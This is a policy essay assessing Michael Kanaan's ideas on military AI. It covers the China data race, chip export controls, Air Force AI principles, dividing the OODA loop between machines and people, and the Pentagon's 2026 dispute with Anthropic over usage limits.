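Kanaan's first premise was common when he was writing. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that presidential candidate Andrew Yang had cited China's vast data in a televised debate as evidence that America was losing. Chatham House (2023) later listed the need for "more data" and the idea that AI development is a race among the entrenched assumptions about AI that misrepresent the evidence.

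In facial recognition, though, there is good evidence for the premise. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), studied Chinese companies that had won police contracts. Some police agencies could collect far more surveillance video than others, so their contracts gave companies much more data to train on. Those companies went on to produce more commercial software than the rest. Because all the companies had won police contracts, the money and prestige of working for the state cannot easily explain the difference.

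An advantage in data from one place does not necessarily carry over to another. Kanaan told VentureBeat that a vision program trained in one Chinese city would not perform well somewhere new without retraining. He said the experience of running cameras, cloud computing and software on a huge scale does carry over. That is a reasonable answer, but it bases the third premise on experience instead of data, and democracies can also acquire that experience.

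The premise is weakest for the large language models that now dominate the field. Street video does not teach a model to write code. And more data is of no use without more computing power, as a standard estimate of the arithmetic needed for training makes clear:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights in the model and *D* the number of pieces of text it trains on. For each piece of text, each weight takes about two operations to produce a prediction and four to work out the correction. Doubling the text therefore doubles the computing, which requires chips, most of them American designs.

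Chinese companies got around part of the American chip controls by renting time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap by requiring data centres to get a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has all of China to draw on for data, so losing rented chips would not slow it down so much if data were the scarce input.

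It is uncertain how long this will last. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They add that better algorithms may eventually let developers use ordinary hardware for work that now requires the best hardware. Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there has been very little agreement on what the controls are for.

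### Russia

Kanaan wrote that Russia uses AI to "level the playing field" against richer countries. He worried that Russia, which earns a lot from selling weapons, might sell AI-guided ones to governments whose citizens cannot hold them to account. He also worried about Russian disinformation, which the country treats as part of national defence, and expected programs that write fluent text to extend its reach. He quoted Hannah Arendt's warning that a people that can no longer believe anything cannot make up its mind, but he declined to say whether Russian propaganda had changed any election.

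The worry about fluent text still seems justified, since any government or private group can now produce it cheaply. Events so far give less support to the worry about arms sales. Russia has needed its weapons for the war in Ukraine, and the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI found that its arms exports fell by 64 percent between 2015–19 and 2020–24. A witness in Canada's parliament also said that Russian and Chinese systems still depend on Western components (openparliament.ca). Russia looks more likely to make dangerous use of foreign technology than to rule the world through its own.

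### "Let's stop trying to out-China China"

Kanaan told VentureBeat that democracies should do what they do best, which is to be accountable, admit mistakes and answer to a public. He does not want them to match China's data collection. He wants to persuade customers abroad that buying Chinese technology means giving up privacy, free speech and oversight, but admitted that this is difficult. On 12 Geniuses he argued that people who make a bunny face on TikTok are training software for the Chinese Communist Party to use against minorities. He called this a "gnarly argument to make" but a correct one, and offered no evidence for the link. He also acknowledged that people ask why they should leave a product when nobody has offered them an alternative.

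*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, that build on Chinese open-weight models. These companies chose the models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good. If companies in San Francisco put price and performance first, a ministry in Nairobi will probably do the same.

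This test differs somewhat from the one Kanaan had in mind, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and send nothing to China. It gives up much less privacy than a country that installs a nationwide Huawei network. It may still become dependent on the model, and the report warns that removing such models later would take years. The report recommends barring them from federal contract work and building up American open models. Building up American models is the practical half of Kanaan's own advice, and it looks more promising than the moral half, which also requires democracies to behave as he says they do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, partly over mass surveillance of Americans, makes that harder to take for granted.

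Kanaan hoped that like-minded countries would act together. The number of national AI strategies has grown since he counted them in 2020, reaching 75 by the end of 2023 according to Stanford's AI Index. But Mishra and colleagues found no global agreement on military AI in 2025, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks such as the G20's 2019 principles and the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process. The closest to what Kanaan wanted is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but excludes national defence.

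Democracies would need an agreement with their rivals to address the military dangers that Scharre describes. The one small example so far came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told PBS that even this apparently simple promise took nearly a year to negotiate. He wants the two governments to build on it. Transformer cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

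## How Kanaan wants the military to adopt AI

Most of Kanaan's advice to the Air Force is about networks, data, software and training rather than AI itself. He thought that a service where these were good could adopt AI fairly easily, and that a service without them would buy AI programs it could not run. As co-chair of the AI team, he helped write this view into the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019).

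### Five principles

Kanaan described the strategy as five principles, a form he borrowed from the investor Ray Dalio. He presented them in a June 2019 speech, which DSIAC's *The Air Force's Five Principles to Advance Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarised, and again that year to Accenture Federal Services:

1. Lower the technical barriers for companies that want to work with the Air Force. He thought the worst position for an organisation was to be both the only developer and the only customer of an expensive technology, so he wanted the service to accept commercial standards.
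2. Treat data as a strategic asset. He said that when a tree falls in a forest, the question now is whether anything was there to measure it. Work that nobody records digitally gives software nothing to learn from.
3. Give everyone access to AI tools that already exist. Companies had published millions of algorithms, and he wanted airmen to use them on routine chores before the service paid for new ones.
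4. Train and value the workforce.
5. Talk openly about the ethical, moral and legal uses of AI.

Kanaan told The Convergence that the team chose principles because it wanted to give people an environment to work in, not supervise them. The principles left a lot open, especially the fifth. In the published strategy, ethics comes under a heading about cooperation with partners, and the only objective there is to "engage in dialogue". The Air Force did not rule any use in or out. It also kept its guide to priorities and prototypes in a separate appendix with restricted circulation, so the public could debate only the principles.

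The third principle has made the most visible progress. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, has reached 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). Progress on the second has been slower. In its April 2026 AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) promises to treat data as a strategic asset, seven years after Kanaan's team made the same promise.

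### AI as "the end state"

Kanaan told Pondering AI in 2021 that AI is "the end state of doing a lot of other things well". He suggested that leaders imagine they already own the best algorithm in the world and ask whether they could deliver it to the people who need it. He thought they usually could not, and that the money should go to removing whatever stands in the way. For example, a program that predicts which aircraft parts are about to fail is no use if mechanics write their repairs on paper or if the computers on the flight line cannot run it.

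He also distinguished automation from AI: "Automation performs tasks. AI informs jobs." A rule that orders a new tyre after a fixed number of landings is automation without AI. A program that learns from past repairs to predict a pump failure is AI, and it becomes automation too if someone connects it to the ordering system. Kanaan wanted organisations to decide where learning helps and where fixed rules are better. AI agents don't fit his slogan, since they carry out whole series of tasks, but the choice he described still matters because engineers have to test the pump program to find out what it will do, while anyone can tell by reading the tyre rule.

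Kanaan gave three tests for choosing a first project: there should be a large volume of data, a need for quick decisions, and many accurate examples of the work. He said most organisations fail the third test, and that AI is "wholly ineffective" without examples.

That was a sound rule for machine learning in 2021. A unit that wanted software to sort maintenance reports by urgency needed thousands of reports that experts had sorted. A general-purpose language model has already been trained on a large amount of other people's text, so the unit can now describe its categories in a paragraph and start sorting reports the same day.

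But the unit still needs examples to check whether the model is right. If the model's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* reports is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* = 3/*n*. Finding no mistakes in 30 reports therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 10 percent. To rule out rates above 1 percent, the unit needs about 300 reports with no mistakes. An organisation without good records can now get a working tool but cannot tell how well it works. Kanaan's third test still holds much as he stated it where little public material exists, as with the signals of a new enemy radar.

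Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's programme for battle networks, offered a partial substitute for examples. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he wanted to keep uses narrow enough that operators know roughly what the answer should look like and can question the software's output. Operators could then catch gross errors, but probably not subtle ones.

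### Programming as a foreign language

The Computer Language Initiative was Kanaan's most original proposal. The American military gives recruits an aptitude test for learning foreign languages and a proficiency test for languages they already speak. Good scores can lead to special assignments and, for languages the military needs, extra pay. Neither test covered programming. Kanaan called this a holdover from "an earlier analog age" and wanted the Air Force to test and reward skill in Python or Java as it does skill in Arabic. In Breese's *Open Code*, an article in the Air Force's magazine, Kanaan imagines airmen across the force writing programs to solve problems in their own jobs, though he did not want every airman to become a hacker.

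The comparison between programming languages and foreign languages works best as a point about administration. The military's foreign language system lets it find a scarce skill in people whose job titles give no hint of it. Its records show that a cook speaks Arabic, but not that he writes Python. More than 2,700 airmen had come forward by the time of the 2019 podcast.

The scientific evidence for this is mixed. Kanaan cited a study in which programming languages stimulated three of the five brain areas that foreign languages do. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned people reading code and found that they mainly used brain areas for general problem-solving. But *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues,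 2020) found that language aptitude predicted success in learning Python better than numeracy did, though reasoning and memory mattered more. The Air Force would therefore have needed to develop a new aptitude test rather than relabel an existing one.

The initiative was the first workforce objective in the 2019 strategy, but the tests did not yet exist, and it is unclear whether they or the pay were ever introduced. The need has also changed, because AI now writes code from instructions in plain English. Kanaan partly expected this in 2019, when he said programming languages were becoming less constrained. The Department of the Air Force now wants everyone to have basic AI literacy, and its list of skills for AI work includes statistical reasoning and critical thinking. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes an August 2026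 RAND report that recommended treating AI as a readiness issue in those fields and letting people build skills through a series of certificates.

### The AI Accelerator and the need for people who stay

Kanaan could try out some of this in his next post, at the AI Accelerator. He told AI Magazine that it ran flagship research projects, developed AI education for all ranks, and led discussion of ethics and safety. Early projects included foreign-language training, drone swarms for humanitarian missions, and weather estimates for places without a ground station.

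Magnetic navigation is a good example of the research. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others, so an aircraft with a sensor and a magnetic map can work out where it is when an enemy jams GPS. The aircraft's own metal and wiring also disturb the sensor, but machine learning can help estimate that disturbance and subtract it. A team tried a sensor on a C-17 transport aircraft in August 2021, and the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator has since announced a successful real-time demonstration.

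The Accelerator's home page also advertises a four-month fellowship, courses and workshops, but gives no figures for accuracy gained or hours saved. The projects may well be good research, but it is harder to judge whether they have changed how the Air Force works.

Nolan Sweeney, an Air Force officer, thought the service had still not organised itself for that change. In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025), a June brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he argues that countries gained more from past technologies by spreading them widely than by inventing them. He wants AI engineers inside ordinary units, where they can see which chores waste people's time. He also wants one general in charge of AI for six to ten years, because an officer in a normal posting spends the first year learning the job and soon loses influence as their departure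 nears. Kanaan's own move to MIT, about four months after the Air Force published its strategy in September 2019, fits this complaint about short postings.

Sweeney's main evidence is a set of successful innovators who stayed in their posts for a long time, such as Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactor programme for 33 years. Sweeney does not look at leaders who stayed as long and achieved little, so we cannot tell from these cases how much tenure helps. He also does not measure how many units use AI. His warning about retention has firmer support, because the Air Force was short of 1,848 pilots in August 2024 and so already struggles to keep people whose skills take years to build.

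### Machines observe and orient, people decide and act

John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, described a contest as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). Whoever completes the loop faster gains an advantage. Kanaan would give the first two steps to machines, because those steps involve gathering and sorting information, and keep the last two for people. He thought this would help organisations choose projects and calm fears of "scary AI making decisions".

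Sweeney describes a case that shows the division at its best. Four fighters are defending a valuable aircraft, and at least two must stay with it at all times. Then their tanker moves. One pair has to fly to the tanker, refuel and return before the other pair can go. If the flight to the tanker takes *t* minutes, refuelling takes *s* minutes, each fighter burns *b* pounds of fuel a minute and *r* is the reserve, then each fighter in the second pair needs this much fuel when the first pair leaves:

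*F* = *r* + *b*(3*t* + *s*)

If the reserve is 2,000 pounds, fuel burns at 100 pounds a minute and refuelling takes ten minutes, *F* is 7,500 pounds when the tanker is 15 minutes away. It rises to 10,500 pounds if the tanker moves to 25 minutes away.

In the observe step, software collects the fuel levels and the tanker's new position. In the orient step, it calculates that fighters with 9,000 pounds of fuel each, which was enough before the tanker moved, can no longer follow the plan. The flight lead then decides whether to ask the tanker to come closer, call for relief or accept a gap in the defence, and the pilots act on the decision. The arithmetic is easy, but a pilot watching for enemy aircraft may get it wrong.

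Now suppose the software uses a burn rate of 100 pounds a minute when the fighters are burning 120. With the tanker at its original distance, they need 8,600 pounds, but the screen shows 7,500. The flight lead still makes the decision, but it is a bad one. The same can happen if the screen lists two options and leaves out a third. Kanaan saw this problem in social media, where feeds filter what people see, and he said that people make poor choices when what they see is not representative. This weakens his reassurance about scary AI, because a machine that only orients can still largely determine what a person decides.

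One of Kanaan's own examples also goes beyond observing and orienting. He listed face recognition on a phone under those two steps, but the phone unlocks when it finds a match, without waiting for someone to decide.

The division is harder to maintain when there is little time to respond. At a September panel on defence against drones, Michael Hiatt of the weapons company Epirus said that crews may have only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). He expects people to start in the loop and end up out of it. Hiatt sells such defences, so he has an interest in saying this, but the problem is real, because a person with two seconds to approve a shot is hardly deciding anything. People can still make real decisions earlier, by setting where the weapon may fire, at what and for how long.

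The Air Force has moved away from Kanaan's division of the four steps between people and AI. In its 2026 strategy, it uses AI in all four, including "autonomous capabilities" for acting, though it also promises to support human decisions.

### "Let the AI do it"

Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, rejects the division on principle. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reported that he said in July 2026 that once AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", people should leave it to the AI. Machines don't get frightened or tired as soldiers do. If a machine really would kill fewer of the wrong people, then insisting on a human decision leads to needless deaths. Kendall's conditions were that the service must test that the system does exactly what it should, train its operators, and be confident that it outperforms people even at their best.

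Kanaan's evidence comes from simpler problems than the one he wants to solve. He flew in an F-16 under AI control and judged it as good as the best pilots at close manoeuvring. He had earlier described the contest as roughly even, against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience (Defense One, 2024). But the AI already knew which aircraft was its opponent. His other example, a rifle range with pop-up targets, also has clear rules. Sweeney calls such settings "bounded" and war "unbounded", because in war people hide, deceive and do things nobody planned for. An AI's skill at flying is therefore weak evidence that it can tell a combatant from a civilian.

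Sweeney's approach seems better than Kanaan's or Kendall's. He would assign tasks to machines based on how simple, tiring or dangerous the tasks are, regardless of which step of the loop they belong to. A machine might then act alone against an incoming missile, but in a crowded town people would check even its observations.

It is still unclear whether airmen will use the systems. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. The permissions matter as much as the comfort, because an agent that can send orders can do more damage than one that can only read files. MeriTalk reported that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, told an audience that systems were becoming more powerful but less explainable, so trust would also have to come from leadership, culture and risk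 management. But more trust is not always better, since the crew in the refuelling example would have been safer with a little less.

### The question after a mistake

Kanaan assumed that AI would make mistakes. He told Pondering AI that leaders should prepare to answer in public when asked "What due diligence did you perform" before the AI made its mistake or harmed someone. He thought many organisations would have no answer. Calling a lawyer the night before release would not be enough, because the answer has to cover the choice of supplier, the data, the testing, and the repeated checks after people start using the system.

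For the refuelling software, a good answer would include who checked the burn rates, in what conditions, and who had the authority to switch the software off. Sweeney sensibly adds that nobody should try out a new fuel planner on a flight across an ocean. He would also use the Air Force's existing system for investigating accidents. Kanaan's question gives leaders a reason to keep records that would help prevent the next mistake, though it does not prevent one by itself.

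The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 differs from Kanaan's approach in emphasis. It treats testing, certification and approval to run software as possible barriers, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. There is a reasonable case for this, because if approval takes a year, troops get a model that is several generations old, and an enemy may not wait. Kanaan himself talked of "hacking the bureaucracy" in 2019, but he added that bureaucracy exists for good reasons, including due diligence. A leader who waives a test to save time, even for reasons they can explain, won't know what it would have found.

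### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Kanaan's first principle is to buy commercial technology, but he did not address the possibility that a company selling AI to the military might want a say in how the military uses it. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

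Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that AI lets the government assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from data it can lawfully buy. The government believes that elected officials and the law should set the limits. In its 2026 strategy, the Department of the Air Force says it will prefer suppliers whose models it can use for "any lawful purpose", so that law rather than "arbitrary private-sector policy" governs their use.

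The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

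Both sides could quote Kanaan. In 2019 he called it "patently absurd" to think that a representative government should not be trusted with AI. He often pointed out that companies answer to shareholders while governments answer to citizens. But he also said that developers cannot absolve themselves of responsibility for what others do with their work.

The government is right that a military cannot easily fight while following different rules for each supplier's product, especially if a supplier might change its rules during a war. But "any lawful purpose" is only as strict as the law, and American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The government can also buy elsewhere if a supplier declines to sell for some uses. Punishing that supplier for asking for limits, however, makes the open debate in Kanaan's fifth principle riskier for the next company. Congress could settle the dispute over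 the two uses by writing limits that bind the Pentagon whichever model it buys.
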